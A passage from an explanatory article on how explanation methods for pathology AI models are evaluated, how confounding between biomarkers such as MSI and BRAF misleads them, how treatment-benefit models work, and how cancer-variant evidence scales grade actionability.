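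All six methods score patches individually, so they can't show when a prediction depends on a combination of patches. The model's accuracy also matters, as it does with gene rankings. The TP53 models had AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.71, so even a perfect explanation of their predictions would be weak evidence about TP53.

The HPV task shows what a more faithful heatmap makes possible. HPV causes some head and neck cancers, and pathologists normally confirm it with a protein stain or a molecular test. The model they examined predicted it from the ordinary slide with an AUC of 0.90. For each HPV-positive tumour, the researchers took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores, used software to identify the cells in them, and grouped the slides by the mix of cells. They found four groups and one outlier:

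- In one group, inflammatory cells inside the tumour made up about 44% of the cells in the top patches. This is a known sign of HPV.
- In another, many of the cells were inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-positive tumours often arise there, so the model may have recognised the organ rather than the infection.
- In the third group, about 74% were tumour cells, with few inflammatory cells. A pathologist found no typical signs of HPV on five of these slides, which looked more like HPV-negative tumours.
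- In the fourth, none of the cell types that set the other groups apart was prominent.

The tonsil group may reflect confounding, which could be tested by checking whether the model wrongly labels HPV-negative tonsil tumours as positive. The third group is the most interesting for biomarker discovery, since the model may have used a pattern that pathologists don't yet know. However, only 42 of the 412 tumours in the dataset were HPV-positive, so the groups are small and the pattern is still a hypothesis. The researchers could not have found the groups from the heatmaps alone, because they also had to count what was in the highlighted patches.

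### Editing the tissue and rerunning the model

A more direct way to find out what affects a prediction is to change the tissue and see how the prediction changes, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The crudest version covers part of the slide with a solid colour, but Innani and colleagues warn that the covered patches look like no real tissue and can distort the result.

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIPPO, an early alternative. It adds or removes whole patches, as patch flipping does, but lets the user choose them to answer a specific question. A researcher can delete everything a pathologist outlined as tumour, delete the patches with the highest attention, or have the software search for the patches that raise the prediction most.

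Researchers trained models to detect breast cancer in lymph nodes, using six foundation models. The best model built on one of them, UNI, classified every test slide correctly. But when the researchers deleted the tumour from the slides that had it, the model still reported cancer in about 27% of them (specificity 0.73), so it was evidently using tissue outside the tumour as well. Some of the other models missed small tumours, and the standard test scores revealed neither problem.

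HIPPO also showed that regions with high attention sometimes moved a survival prediction in an unexpected direction, as patch 1 did in the example above. The researchers also digitally added melanoma patients' own tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (immune cells that have entered the tumour), and the predicted outlook improved for some patients. This result supports a claim about the model, but it can't show that adding real cells would help. The researchers present it as a way to generate hypotheses about who might benefit from immunotherapy.

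Deleting a patch removes everything in it, so HIPPO can't separate the effect of the nuclei from that of the stain. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) redraw the tissue instead. Their method starts with a network, trained on 141 million patches, that translates the numbers representing a patch into 12,288 possible concepts, only a few of which are active at once. Many correspond to patterns a pathologist would recognise, such as gland formation or keratin, the tough protein found in skin.

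To turn an HPV-negative slide into an HPV-positive one, SCALE selects a concept typical of HPV-positive slides and the patches the model attends to most. It shifts the numbers for those patches towards the concept, and an image generator draws tissue to match. The software works through overlapping windows to blend the new tissue into the old, since seams could otherwise affect the model's prediction. The original model then makes a prediction for the edited slide.

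The researchers tried nine kinds of edit on 134 slides. The amount of tissue they had to change varied a great deal:

| Edit | Share of patches edited | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Normal colon to tumour | about 6% | near 100% |
| Normal kidney to tumour | about 25% | near 100% |
| Normal breast or lung to tumour | 25% | about 90% |
| HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | near 100% |
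| HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | about 70% |
| Prostate growth pattern 4 to pattern 5 | about 1% | above 90% |

The two HPV rows suggest that the model's prediction is much easier to shift towards "negative" than towards "positive". The prostate row is harder to interpret. Pattern 5 is the most aggressive, so perhaps a model should react to a small amount of it, but such a strong reaction to 1% of the tissue could also mean that the model is responding to an artifact of the generated images.

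In all nine edits, changing the patches with the most attention moved the prediction at least as much as changing random ones. This doesn't contradict the heatmap test. The formula multiplies each patch's evidence by its attention weight, so changing a patch with a large weight tends to have a large effect, whether its original evidence raised or lowered the prediction.

Six pathologists judged 30 cases, two per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more realistic than those from two simpler approaches. In 58 of 60, they chose the edited image over the original as closer to the intended class. Both comparisons set a fairly low bar, because the rival images often had visible flaws and the original image belonged to a different class.

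SCALE also chooses its concepts because they are linked to the target class, so a shift in the expected direction is partly built in. A surprising result would be more informative. If the prediction changed while the tissue still looked the same to a pathologist, the model might be relying on staining or background texture, and if it stayed the same after a convincing edit, the model might not be using a feature that pathologists use. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their edits apply to whole patches and can't yet target individual glands or cells, so several features may change together. *CPathOGen*, from October 2026, describes a tighter control that checks each generated image for the requested change before giving it to the model.

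### What pathologists' ratings measure

Many studies evaluate explanations by asking pathologists to judge them. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of heatmap on 25 cases, where the task was to predict HER2 status or find mitoses (dividing cells). Four senior and four junior pathologists in Germany and China ranked the unlabelled maps by biological relevance. The paper's own method, CytoMap, came first in 86% of the senior pathologists' rankings and 97% of the junior pathologists' rankings.

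CytoMap highlights small groups of cells rather than broad areas, which is closer to how pathologists examine a slide. But it is an attention heatmap that the software has smoothed and stripped of weak signals. This processing makes the map easier to read but no more faithful, and the pathologists could not judge faithfulness by looking.

The study's review of wrong HER2 predictions is more informative than its rankings. Pathologists attributed 46% of the errors to maps that mixed tumour with background and 39% to a focus on non-cancerous tissue. In the remaining 15%, the map highlighted the right tissue but the prediction was still wrong, so a sensible heatmap does not guarantee a correct prediction. The pathologists also rated the maps' clinical usefulness fairly high whether the prediction was right or wrong.

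The HER2 accuracy figures also need some caution. The model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 0.987, but the team left out the ambiguous middle category of HER2 staining. They also split the images at random rather than by patient, so tissue from the same patient may have appeared in both training and testing.

*Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker et al., 2025) reports a study at one German hospital in which 15 pathologists rated five methods for explaining Gleason grades, which describe how abnormal the glands in a prostate cancer look. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations on ten slides. Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions, came first in 66% of the rankings, and its predecessor, Grad-CAM, was most often second. In 29 of the 44 evaluations the pathologists agreed that explanations were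 helpful, and in 27 that explanations made the AI more trustworthy.

During the study, the researchers discovered that one of the two Grad-CAM overlays was inverted, so it highlighted the regions that mattered least. Grad-CAM still finished second overall, which suggests that people can like an explanation that is wrong. The evidence is limited, though, because the other overlay, which showed each grade separately, was correct, and the pathologists preferred it in 33 of 44 evaluations.

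In the study by Manz and colleagues, integrated gradients received five negative comments and no positive ones, apparently because it produces scattered dots that are hard to read. Yet it was one of the three most faithful methods in the tests by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different kinds of model, and Manz and colleagues applied the method to pixels rather than patches. Still, it suggests that a developer who chooses a method by popularity could end up with a less faithful one.

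The display caused some of the pathologists' difficulties. Red usually means malignant in pathology software, but on some of the heatmaps it marked areas that were important to the model, which confused people. The researchers chose slides that the AI had generally graded correctly, so the study can't show whether explanations help pathologists notice its mistakes.

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, worked with pathologists to study what a model has learned about each tissue type, rather than individual predictions. The software starts from a random image and adjusts it 8,192 times to raise the model's score for one class, such as smooth muscle. If the result looks like smooth muscle to a pathologist, the model has probably learned features similar to those pathologists look for.

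Four pathologists labelled real and generated images of nine types of tissue found in colorectal samples. Agreement, measured with kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for generated ones. Fat and clusters of immune cells stayed recognisable, but the pathologists often disagreed about smooth muscle and the fibrous tissue around a tumour. They found it harder still to recognise individual cancer types in generated images. Gustav and colleagues state that their statistics measure whether experts recognise the same patterns, not whether an explanation is correct.

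Agreement with a pathologist therefore shows that an explanation is plausible and readable. Disagreement can be valuable, because a faithful heatmap that highlights the edge of the slide immediately reveals a problem. Approval is much weaker evidence, because almost any map that highlights tumour will look reasonable for almost any tumour marker. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also warn that experts may interpret a heatmap to fit their expectations. For markers that nobody can see under a microscope, pathologists have no reliable standard. Rejecting the heatmap on the five unusual HPV slides because it highlighted unexpected tissue would have meant discarding the most interesting lead.

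### Checking heatmaps against measured gene expression

Spatial transcriptomics gives researchers a standard for checking heatmaps that doesn't depend on visual judgment of the tissue. It measures RNA at known positions across a tissue slice, so researchers can overlay a map of gene activity on the heatmap and see whether the two match.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tried this on slides from four breast cancer patients. They divided each slide into blocks of up to 100 patches and trained a model to predict a gene's total expression in each block, without data on where in the block the gene was expressed. They did this for FASN, which is involved in making fats, and ERBB2, which encodes HER2. They trained on three slides, made heatmaps for the fourth, and repeated this until each slide had been left out of training once.

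For FASN, the heatmaps from Single, LRP and integrated gradients correlated with measured expression at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. Correlations for ERBB2 were less consistent, ranging from 0.64 on the best slide to about 0.15 on the worst. Attention heatmaps matched less well for both genes. This is good evidence that a model can locate a gene's activity after learning only from totals, but it comes from four patients and two genes that the researchers selected partly because they could train a good model for them.

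Srikanthan and colleagues checked attention heatmaps for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Their models predicted five DNA changes, including TP53 mutations and extra copies of EGFR. The team applied the models to 18 tumour samples with spatial data and compared 87 signatures, ranging from single genes to whole pathways, between the 10% of spots with the most attention and the 10% with the least.

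The study measured the differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.329 for pathways and 0.055 for single genes. The strongest matches were with DNA repair, energy production and cell division, while T cells showed almost no difference (0.002). The study concludes that attention follows broad programmes of gene activity rather than individual genes. Part of the gap between pathways and genes may arise because a pathway score averages many genes and is less noisy than a measurement of one.

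The study also gives evidence against the common habit of judging heatmaps by how tidy they look. ResNet50, an older network pretrained on everyday photographs, produced the smoothest maps, with large continuous highlighted areas, but its pathway score was only 0.161, compared with an average of 0.363 for the five pathology foundation models. The foundation models also differed from one another. GigaPath's attention was higher in areas where nerve-cell genes were more active (0.355), while H-Optimus-1's was lower there (−0.200), so two laboratories using different models could draw different conclusions about the same tumour. Overall, differences between tumours had a much larger effect than the choice of foundation model.

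These results are compatible with attention's poor performance in the patch-flipping test, because a heatmap can match real biology and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Some of the glioblastoma models also predicted poorly. The best model trained only to predict extra copies of the gene PDGFRA had an AUC of 0.55 in the original group of patients. Srikanthan and colleagues acknowledge that attention and gene activity may be linked only through the appearance of the tissue. Areas full of dividing tumour cells look distinctive, and if a model gave them high weights, its attention would match the cell-division pathways whichever mutation it was trained to predict.

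## Correlation, cause and treatment benefit

A heatmap can accurately show which tissue a model used and still mislead, because that tissue may reflect something other than the biomarker the model was trained to predict. In colorectal cancer, for example, BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), which tend to look distinctive, with many immune cells, pools of mucus and solid sheets of tumour cells. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore do well by recognising MSI.

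### A model that detects only MSI

Suppose a hospital has 100 colorectal tumours:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No MSI | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

A model that detects only MSI, and detects it perfectly, labels every MSI tumour "BRAF-mutated". It finds 10 of the 14 mutations (71%) and correctly labels 76 of the other 86 tumours unmutated (88%), which gives an AUC of 0.80. But it gives the same answer for every tumour within each group (20 MSI, 80 non-MSI), so its AUC within either group is 0.50, no better than guessing.

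A faithful heatmap for this model would highlight the immune cells and the mucus. Deleting those patches would lower the predicted probability of a BRAF mutation, so the heatmap would pass a patch-flipping test. A pathologist might also approve of it, because many BRAF-mutated tumours have these features. The claim about the model would be correct, but none of this would support the biological claim that the BRAF mutation produces the pattern.

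The mistake matters because the two markers lead to different treatments. MSI-high tumours are candidates for immunotherapy, whereas doctors treat BRAF V600E tumours with drugs that block BRAF and EGFR. If doctors relied on this model, 10 patients without the mutation would get a BRAF drug, and four patients with it would not.

The model would also fail in a clinic where the two markers rarely occur together. In people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that causes MSI, tumours almost never have the V600E mutation. Suppose such a clinic sees 100 tumours, 60 with MSI, and the mutation occurs in one of those 60 and two of the other 40. The model would flag the 60 with MSI and be wrong about 59 of them, but its heatmaps would look the same as before.

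### Subgroup tests in four cancers

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) investigated how common this problem is, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured which biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude each other in each cohort. They then trained models to predict biomarkers from slides and calculated the AUC separately for patients who were alike in another respect, such as whether they had a particular other mutation, their total number of mutations, or their tumour's grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks). A model that had learned only the effects of its own biomarker should do about as well within these subgroups as overall.

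Accuracy often fell. The researchers' replies to referees, in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, include AUCs for models that predict TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer. The models used features from TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on about 330,000 slides. The researchers developed them on TCGA tumours and tested them on CPTAC, a separate collection.

| Model | Tumours | All grades | High grade only |
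|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts TP53 alone | TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Predicts several biomarkers together | TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Predicts TP53 alone | CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers together | CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

A referee suggested building the links between biomarkers into the training. Predicting several biomarkers together is a simple way to do this. It raised the AUCs in the new cohort, but they were still lower within the high-grade group.

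Another of the team's TP53 models had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours from TCGA but 0.36 on those from CPTAC, where it usually ranked tumours without the mutation above those with it. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours than in lower-grade ones in TCGA, but less common in CPTAC. That can't be the whole explanation, because every tumour in this comparison was high grade. The model may have relied on finer differences in appearance, or the group may have been small enough for chance to affect the result.

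In breast cancer, the researchers trained a separate TP53 model for each grade. The AUC was about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on all grades, though part of that drop probably comes from having fewer training patients. They repeated the grade analysis in 717 White patients to check whether patients' backgrounds explained the pattern. The drop persisted, as the AUC for predicting the oestrogen receptor, which guides hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in the lowest grade.

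Comparing the AI models with grade alone is perhaps the most important test for clinicians, because pathologists already record the grade. For some biomarkers, the models scored just over 80% and grade alone scored about 75%, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. Those models add some information beyond grade, but much less than a score of 80% suggests.

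Dawood and colleagues conclude that current slide models can't replace molecular testing but may, with caution, help decide which patients to test first or at all. One referee asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction of a receptor when a standard stain measures it directly. The researchers agreed that the stain should remain the standard. They saw a role for slide models where tissue is scarce, in large research studies, and in pre-screening followed by a confirmatory test.

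If the hospital in the invented example used the flags for triage and sequenced only the 20 flagged tumours, it would avoid 80 tests but miss four of the 14 mutations, all in patients without MSI. The researchers did not set a minimum AUC for triage, because the right level depends on how common the marker is and how much harm a mistake does. They do ask for accuracy to hold up across grades and mutation counts.

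### Whether MSI is a confounder

Some developers of slide models had already found the same dependence. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, August 2025) reported a single model that predicts many genetic changes at once, trained on 731 patients and tested mainly on another 645. Its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF, the latter close to the invented model's 0.80. Among patients without MSI, its AUCs for the mutations examined were only about 0.60 to 0.70. That is better than guessing, so the model probably detected a little more than MSI, but the researchers describe the discrimination as minimal.

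One tumour had MSI but no BRAF mutation, yet the model gave it high scores for both. The two heatmaps highlighted similar areas of the tumour, where a pathologist found the mucus-rich growth typical of MSI. Both heatmaps may have been faithful to the model even though its BRAF prediction was wrong.

Removing MSI from the training targets barely changed the BRAF results, with an AUC of 0.82 instead of 0.83 in one cohort. This is unsurprising because the slides still contain the visual signs of MSI, and a model can learn to use them from the BRAF labels alone.

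Dawood and colleagues treat linked biomarkers as confounders that stop a model from isolating the one it is supposed to predict. Gustav and colleagues instead call the appearance of MSI tumours an "integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", because several genetic changes occur together in these tumours and share the same look.

The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. If a mutation helps make a tumour high grade, comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the real signal. A lower AUC within a grade therefore doesn't prove that the overall result was false. But a doctor choosing a drug for a patient without MSI needs a model that works for such patients, so poor performance in that group matters whatever its cause. Gustav and colleagues also recommend subgroup analysis, and they propose their model for pre-screening.

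Developers have had more success identifying technical shortcuts. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a team that identified the source project and the glass slide as sources of bias and used adversarial training to counter them. In adversarial training, a second network tries to guess the source from the first network's features, and the first network is penalised when the guess is right. This is reasonable for a glass slide, which is unrelated to the tumour's biology. It is riskier for microsatellite instability (MSI), because removing all features associated with MSI could also remove features that BRAF mutations produce.

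### From predicting risk to estimating benefit

Even a model that detected BRAF mutations perfectly would not show which drug works better. Most of the models described so far predict a label or an outcome, and attribution can only divide that prediction among the inputs. An input that affects how much better one drug works than another may have little influence on the overall outcome.

Take the two markers from the earlier response table, where marker 1 is prognostic and marker 2 is predictive, and put them in one population. The response rate is 20% with neither marker. Marker 1 adds 30 points on either drug, and marker 2 adds 30 points on drug A only. Half of patients have each marker, and the markers are independent. For a patient with both, the SHAP scores are:

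| What the model predicts | Marker 1 | Marker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response on drug A | +15 points | +15 points |
| Response on drug B | +15 points | 0 |
| Benefit of A over B | 0 | +15 points |

A model trained only on patients who received drug A gives both markers the same score. If a trial gives each drug to half of the patients and the model ignores which drug they got, marker 1 scores +15 and marker 2 scores +7.5, so the marker that matters for choosing a drug ranks second. Only the last row of the table distinguishes the two markers correctly.

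A treatment-effect model aims to predict that last row. Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, give its target, the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

Y(1) is the patient's outcome on drug A and Y(0) the outcome on drug B. X stands for the patient's measured characteristics, such as gene expression, and x for one patient's values. E is the average over all patients with those values, so μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are their average outcomes on drugs A and B. Applying an attribution method to τ shows which characteristics the model uses to predict extra benefit. Crabbé and colleagues mainly used integrated gradients.

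Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both drugs. One solution is to train a model for each drug and subtract their predictions, but errors in the models can then look like benefit. If marker 1 has the same effect under both drugs, but the drug A model estimates it at 32 points and the drug B model at 26, the subtraction gives a 6-point benefit that doesn't exist. Crabbé and colleagues warn that such models are not guaranteed to distinguish prognostic from predictive characteristics.

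Another solution is to give each patient a stand-in value for the missing difference and train one model on those values. In the simplest version, for a trial that assigns half its patients to each drug, a response on drug A counts as +2, a response on drug B as −2, and no response as 0. Suppose ten similar patients split evenly between the drugs, and four respond on A and one on B. The values average (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, which equals the difference between the response rates of 80% on A and 20% on B. Individual values are very noisy, so the method needs many patients.

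Attribution always ranks some marker first, even when no marker affects the treatment benefit. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated this case 500 times with 30 biomarkers, so each should have come first about 3% of the time. With SHAP on a random forest, some continuous biomarkers came first about 15% of the time, while yes-or-no biomarkers rarely did. The bias came from the forest, which can split a continuous measurement at many points but a yes-or-no one at only one. A researcher using this method could easily conclude, wrongly, that a gene's expression level is a better marker than a mutation.

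*Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis* (2024) found that maps of predicted benefit could pick out predictive features in simulated data, but that these were hard to separate from prognostic features in the same part of the image. On a tissue slide, both kinds of feature might well be in the tumour.

### What randomisation adds

Treatment-effect models can also be trained on ordinary hospital records, but the records may not contain doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. Suppose drugs A and B work equally well, and half of patients are fit and half are frail. With either drug, 60% of fit patients and 20% of frail patients respond. Among patients with a certain marker, doctors give drug A to the fit and drug B to the frail. For everyone else, they choose without regard to fitness.

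| | Response on drug A | Response on drug B | Apparent gain from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker positive | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Marker negative | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The marker looks strongly predictive of treatment benefit, and a faithful explanation of a treatment-effect model would rank it first, even though the drugs are equally effective. If the records included fitness, the model could compare fit patients with each other, but it could not compare the drugs in fit, marker-positive patients because none of them received drug B.

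*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) states the assumptions that rule out such errors. Among patients with the same measured characteristics, the choice of drug must be unrelated to how they would have fared on either drug (exchangeability). Every type of patient must have had some chance of getting each drug (positivity). Each patient's recorded outcome must be the one they would have on the drug they received (consistency). Random assignment secures exchangeability and positivity by design for the patients in the trial, and it also balances unmeasured characteristics.

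Trials do not randomise marker status, however, so a marker that passes an interaction test in a randomised trial may still be a proxy for something else, as MSI was for BRAF. It can still guide treatment in patients like those in the trial, but it may fail where the marker and the factor it stands for no longer occur together.

Trials are also usually too small for a search through thousands of genes. An interaction is the difference between two treatment effects, each estimated in only part of the trial. With even splits, its standard error is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes four times as many patients. *New artificial intelligence-based biomarkers offer early insight into treatment response*, in ESMO Daily Reporter, describes a recent model that predicts who benefits from adding the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab to a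 standard colorectal cancer regimen. The analysis included 161 patients. If a marker and the treatments split them evenly, each of the four groups would contain about 40. At response rates near 50%, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 31 points in either direction, so an analysis of this size could miss even marker 2's 30-point interaction.

Testing a benefit model is harder than testing a risk model, again because the true benefit for any one patient is unknown. Roblin, Cournède and Michiels (2025), in *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects*, adapted the C-for-benefit measure to survival data. The method pairs patients who received different treatments but had similar predicted benefit, and takes the difference in their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. C-for-benefit is how often pairs with a higher predicted benefit also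 had a higher observed one. On three cancer trial datasets, machine-learning methods often did better than a standard regression model. Forests designed to find interactions had the best C-for-benefit, while neural networks estimated the size of the benefit most accurately. A gene ranking from only one of these models could therefore depend on which measure the researchers used to choose the model.

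### A predictive rule for immunotherapy

*AI-Driven Predictive Biomarker Discovery With Contrastive Learning To Improve Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Arango-Argoty, Bikiel and colleagues, *Cancer Cell*, 2025) presents the Predictive Biomarker Modeling Framework (PBMF), which searches directly for patients who gain more from one treatment than from another. A neural network sorts patients into marker-positive and marker-negative groups. Training rewards it for finding a positive group in which immunotherapy patients outlive those on the other treatment by more than they do in the negative group. A marker linked to equally longer survival on both treatments earns no reward. COMPASS could not learn to separate treatment benefit from generally longer survival, because all its patients received checkpoint inhibitors.

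The main test used OAK, a randomised phase 3 trial that compared atezolizumab with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel in previously treated lung cancer. The researchers trained the framework only on earlier trial data, then applied the resulting rule to OAK. Patients who met the rule had a 15% improvement in survival risk compared with the original trial population. Using only early data makes the test more convincing because it resembles a decision a company might face when designing a phase 3 trial.

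The result is retrospective, and better outcomes among selected patients do not by themselves prove that the marker is predictive. A new trial would have to fix the rule in advance and test the treatment-by-biomarker interaction.

The evidence is weaker for two other phase 3 trials. According to the 2024 preprint by Arango-Argoty and colleagues, the framework learned from studies in which everyone received the same treatment and from synthetic control arms, comparison groups assembled from other data. It found markers with at least a 10% improvement in survival risk, but without randomisation during discovery. AstraZeneca funded the research and employed most of the researchers.

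The explanation here is a short decision tree produced by distillation, which means training the tree to imitate the neural network. Like the rules from ILLUME+, the tree describes the network only as accurately as it imitates it. But if doctors use the tree itself to select patients, the tree becomes the biomarker, and they can read exactly what it measures. Its agreement with the network then matters much less than its results in a trial.

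### What switching off a gene can settle

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher decides which cells lose a gene, so factors that usually vary with that gene no longer confuse the comparison. This resembles randomisation, but of the gene rather than the drug. When Elmarakeby and colleagues disabled MDM4, prostate cancer cells became less viable. This showed that those cells depended on MDM4, which no attribution score could establish.

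Researchers could approach the BRAF question in a similar way, by adding the mutation to tumour cells without MSI, growing them into organoids (small three-dimensional cultures) and checking whether their appearance changes. If it does, the mutation has a visible effect of its own. The question would remain partly open if nothing changed, because organoids usually lack the immune cells that are among the main signs of MSI.

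An experiment can also test whether a gene changes the effect of a drug. If a drug kills 70% of cells with the gene intact and 30% of cells without it, after correcting for deaths that occur without the drug, then the gene affects sensitivity to that drug in those cells. To support a choice between two drugs, researchers would have to test the other drug as well, since losing the gene might protect cells against both.

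These results may not carry over to patients. Completely switching off a gene is different from the modest variation in expression between tumours. Some genes are also essential to every cell. Disabling one would kill any cell line, but that result would not help a doctor tell patients apart.

A marker can be useful for choosing treatment without causing the response. Repairing only the stretches of DNA that a laboratory checks for microsatellite instability (MSI) would probably not change how the tumour responds to pembrolizumab. MSI is still a useful marker because the wider failure of DNA repair that causes errors in those stretches also produces the abnormal proteins that immune cells recognise.

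## Evidence levels and curated databases of cancer variants

Doctors can act on MSI because trials have shown that tumours with it often respond to pembrolizumab. A sequencing report may list many other alterations, but few have evidence of that kind. As *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic* describes, laboratories first judge whether a variant helps the cancer grow (its oncogenicity), then whether it should affect the patient's care (its actionability).

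A variant can be oncogenic, meaning that it contributes to cancer, without being actionable, which often means that it can guide treatment. Most TP53 mutations in tumours help the cancer grow, but most of these have no matching drug. Conversely, some engineered T-cell therapies work only in patients with HLA-A*02:01, an inherited version of an immune gene that plays no part in causing the cancer.

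### Judging whether a variant drives cancer

In 2022 three genetics consortia (ClinGen, the Cancer Genomics Consortium and the Variant Interpretation for Cancer Consortium) published a points system for oncogenicity. A laboratory adds 8 points for very strong evidence that a variant drives cancer, 4 for strong, 2 for moderate and 1 for supporting evidence, and subtracts points for evidence that the variant is harmless. A total of 10 or more means "oncogenic", 6 to 9 "likely oncogenic", and 0 to 5 "uncertain significance". A negative total means "benign" or "likely benign".

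The BRAF V600E mutation swaps one amino acid at position 600 of the BRAF protein, which leaves the protein's growth signal switched on. It reaches exactly 10 points:

| Evidence for BRAF V600E | Strength | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments show that the change activates the protein | Strong | 4 |
| Many tumours have the same change at the same position | Strong | 4 |
| The variant is absent or extremely rare in the general population | Supporting | 1 |
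| Software predicts that the change is harmful | Supporting | 1 |

A newly found variant with only the last two kinds of evidence has 2 points and stays uncertain, even if the software is accurate and the explanation of its prediction is faithful and easy to follow.

*Oncogenicity Variant Interpreter (OncoVI) Supports Harmonized Somatic Variant Interpretation in Precision Oncology* (Carta, Tögel and colleagues, 2026) presents software meant to make interpretation of tumour variants more uniform.

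### Grading the link between a variant and a treatment

The most common scale for actionability in the United States comes from a 2017 guideline by the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the College of American Pathologists (CAP). It has four tiers, which *Efficient Lung Cancer Molecular Diagnostics by Combining Next Generation Sequencing* summarises:

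- Tier I variants have strong clinical significance. At Level A, the FDA has approved a matching therapy or professional guidelines include one. At Level B, well-powered studies support the link and experts agree on it.
- Tier II variants have potential clinical significance. Level C covers drugs approved for a different type of tumour, experimental therapies, and several small studies with some agreement. Level D covers laboratory studies and a few case reports.
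- Tier III variants have unknown significance.
- Tier IV variants are benign or probably benign, often because many people without cancer have them.

A tier applies to a variant in a particular type of cancer, and it can reflect the variant's relevance to diagnosis or prognosis as well as treatment. A Tier I variant therefore doesn't always support choosing a particular drug.

OncoKB, a knowledge base run by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, grades combinations of variant, cancer and drug. At Level 1, the FDA recognises the variant as a predictor of response to an approved drug in that cancer. At Level 2, professional guidelines recommend the drug as standard care for that variant and cancer. At Level 3A, compelling clinical evidence supports the combination in the same cancer, while at Level 3B, the variant is a standard or experimental biomarker in a different cancer. At Level 4,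 compelling laboratory evidence supports the combination.

OncoKB grades drug resistance separately. R1 marks variants that doctors already use as standard evidence that a drug will fail, such as KRAS mutations in colorectal cancer, which make the antibody cetuximab ineffective. R2 marks variants with compelling clinical evidence of resistance that is not yet standard.

Because the levels apply to drugs, one variant can have several at once. In a March 2026 release, OncoKB (2026) raised ERBB2 amplification (extra copies of the gene for HER2) in small bowel cancer from Level 3A to Level 2. US treatment guidelines had added two drug combinations for these patients, trastuzumab with either pertuzumab or tucatinib. A third treatment, trastuzumab deruxtecan, remained at Level 3A.

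The European Society for Medical Oncology's own scale, ESCAT, puts more weight on trial design. *Assessing the Impact of Comprehensive Genomic Profiling on Therapeutic Selection* describes its six tiers. Tier I alterations are ready for routine use, Tier II alterations probably bring a benefit but need more data, and Tier III alterations have shown a benefit in other cancers or resemble alterations that have. Tier IV rests on laboratory evidence. Tier V covers targets worth attacking only in combination with others, and Tier X alterations have no evidence of actionability. *Expert recommendations for PIK3CA testing* gives PIK3CA mutations in breast cancer as an example of the top grade, IA, because prospective trials showed better outcomes with a drug that targets the mutated protein.

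The table also includes CIViC, a free database that grades individual studies.

| Scale | What it grades | Strongest grade | Grade for laboratory evidence alone | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP/ASCO/CAP | The clinical importance of a variant in one type of cancer, for treatment, diagnosis or prognosis | Tier I, Level A | Tier II, Level D | Same grades |
| OncoKB | The match between a variant, a cancer and a drug | Level 1 | Level 4 | R1 and R2 |
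| ESCAT | The trial evidence that matching a drug to an alteration helps patients | Tier IA | Tier IV | No separate grades |
| CIViC | The kind of study behind one statement | Level A | Level D | A separate field |
| Oncogenicity rules | Whether a variant helps cancer grow | Oncogenic | At most 4 points for each kind of experiment | Does not apply |

None of the treatment scales requires the treatment-by-biomarker interaction test described earlier, so a drug like vemurafenib can reach the top grade based on trials that enrolled only patients with the mutation. Such trials would be weak evidence for a score that a model computes from hundreds of genes, because nobody knows in advance that patients with a low score won't benefit.

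### The same mutation in two cancers

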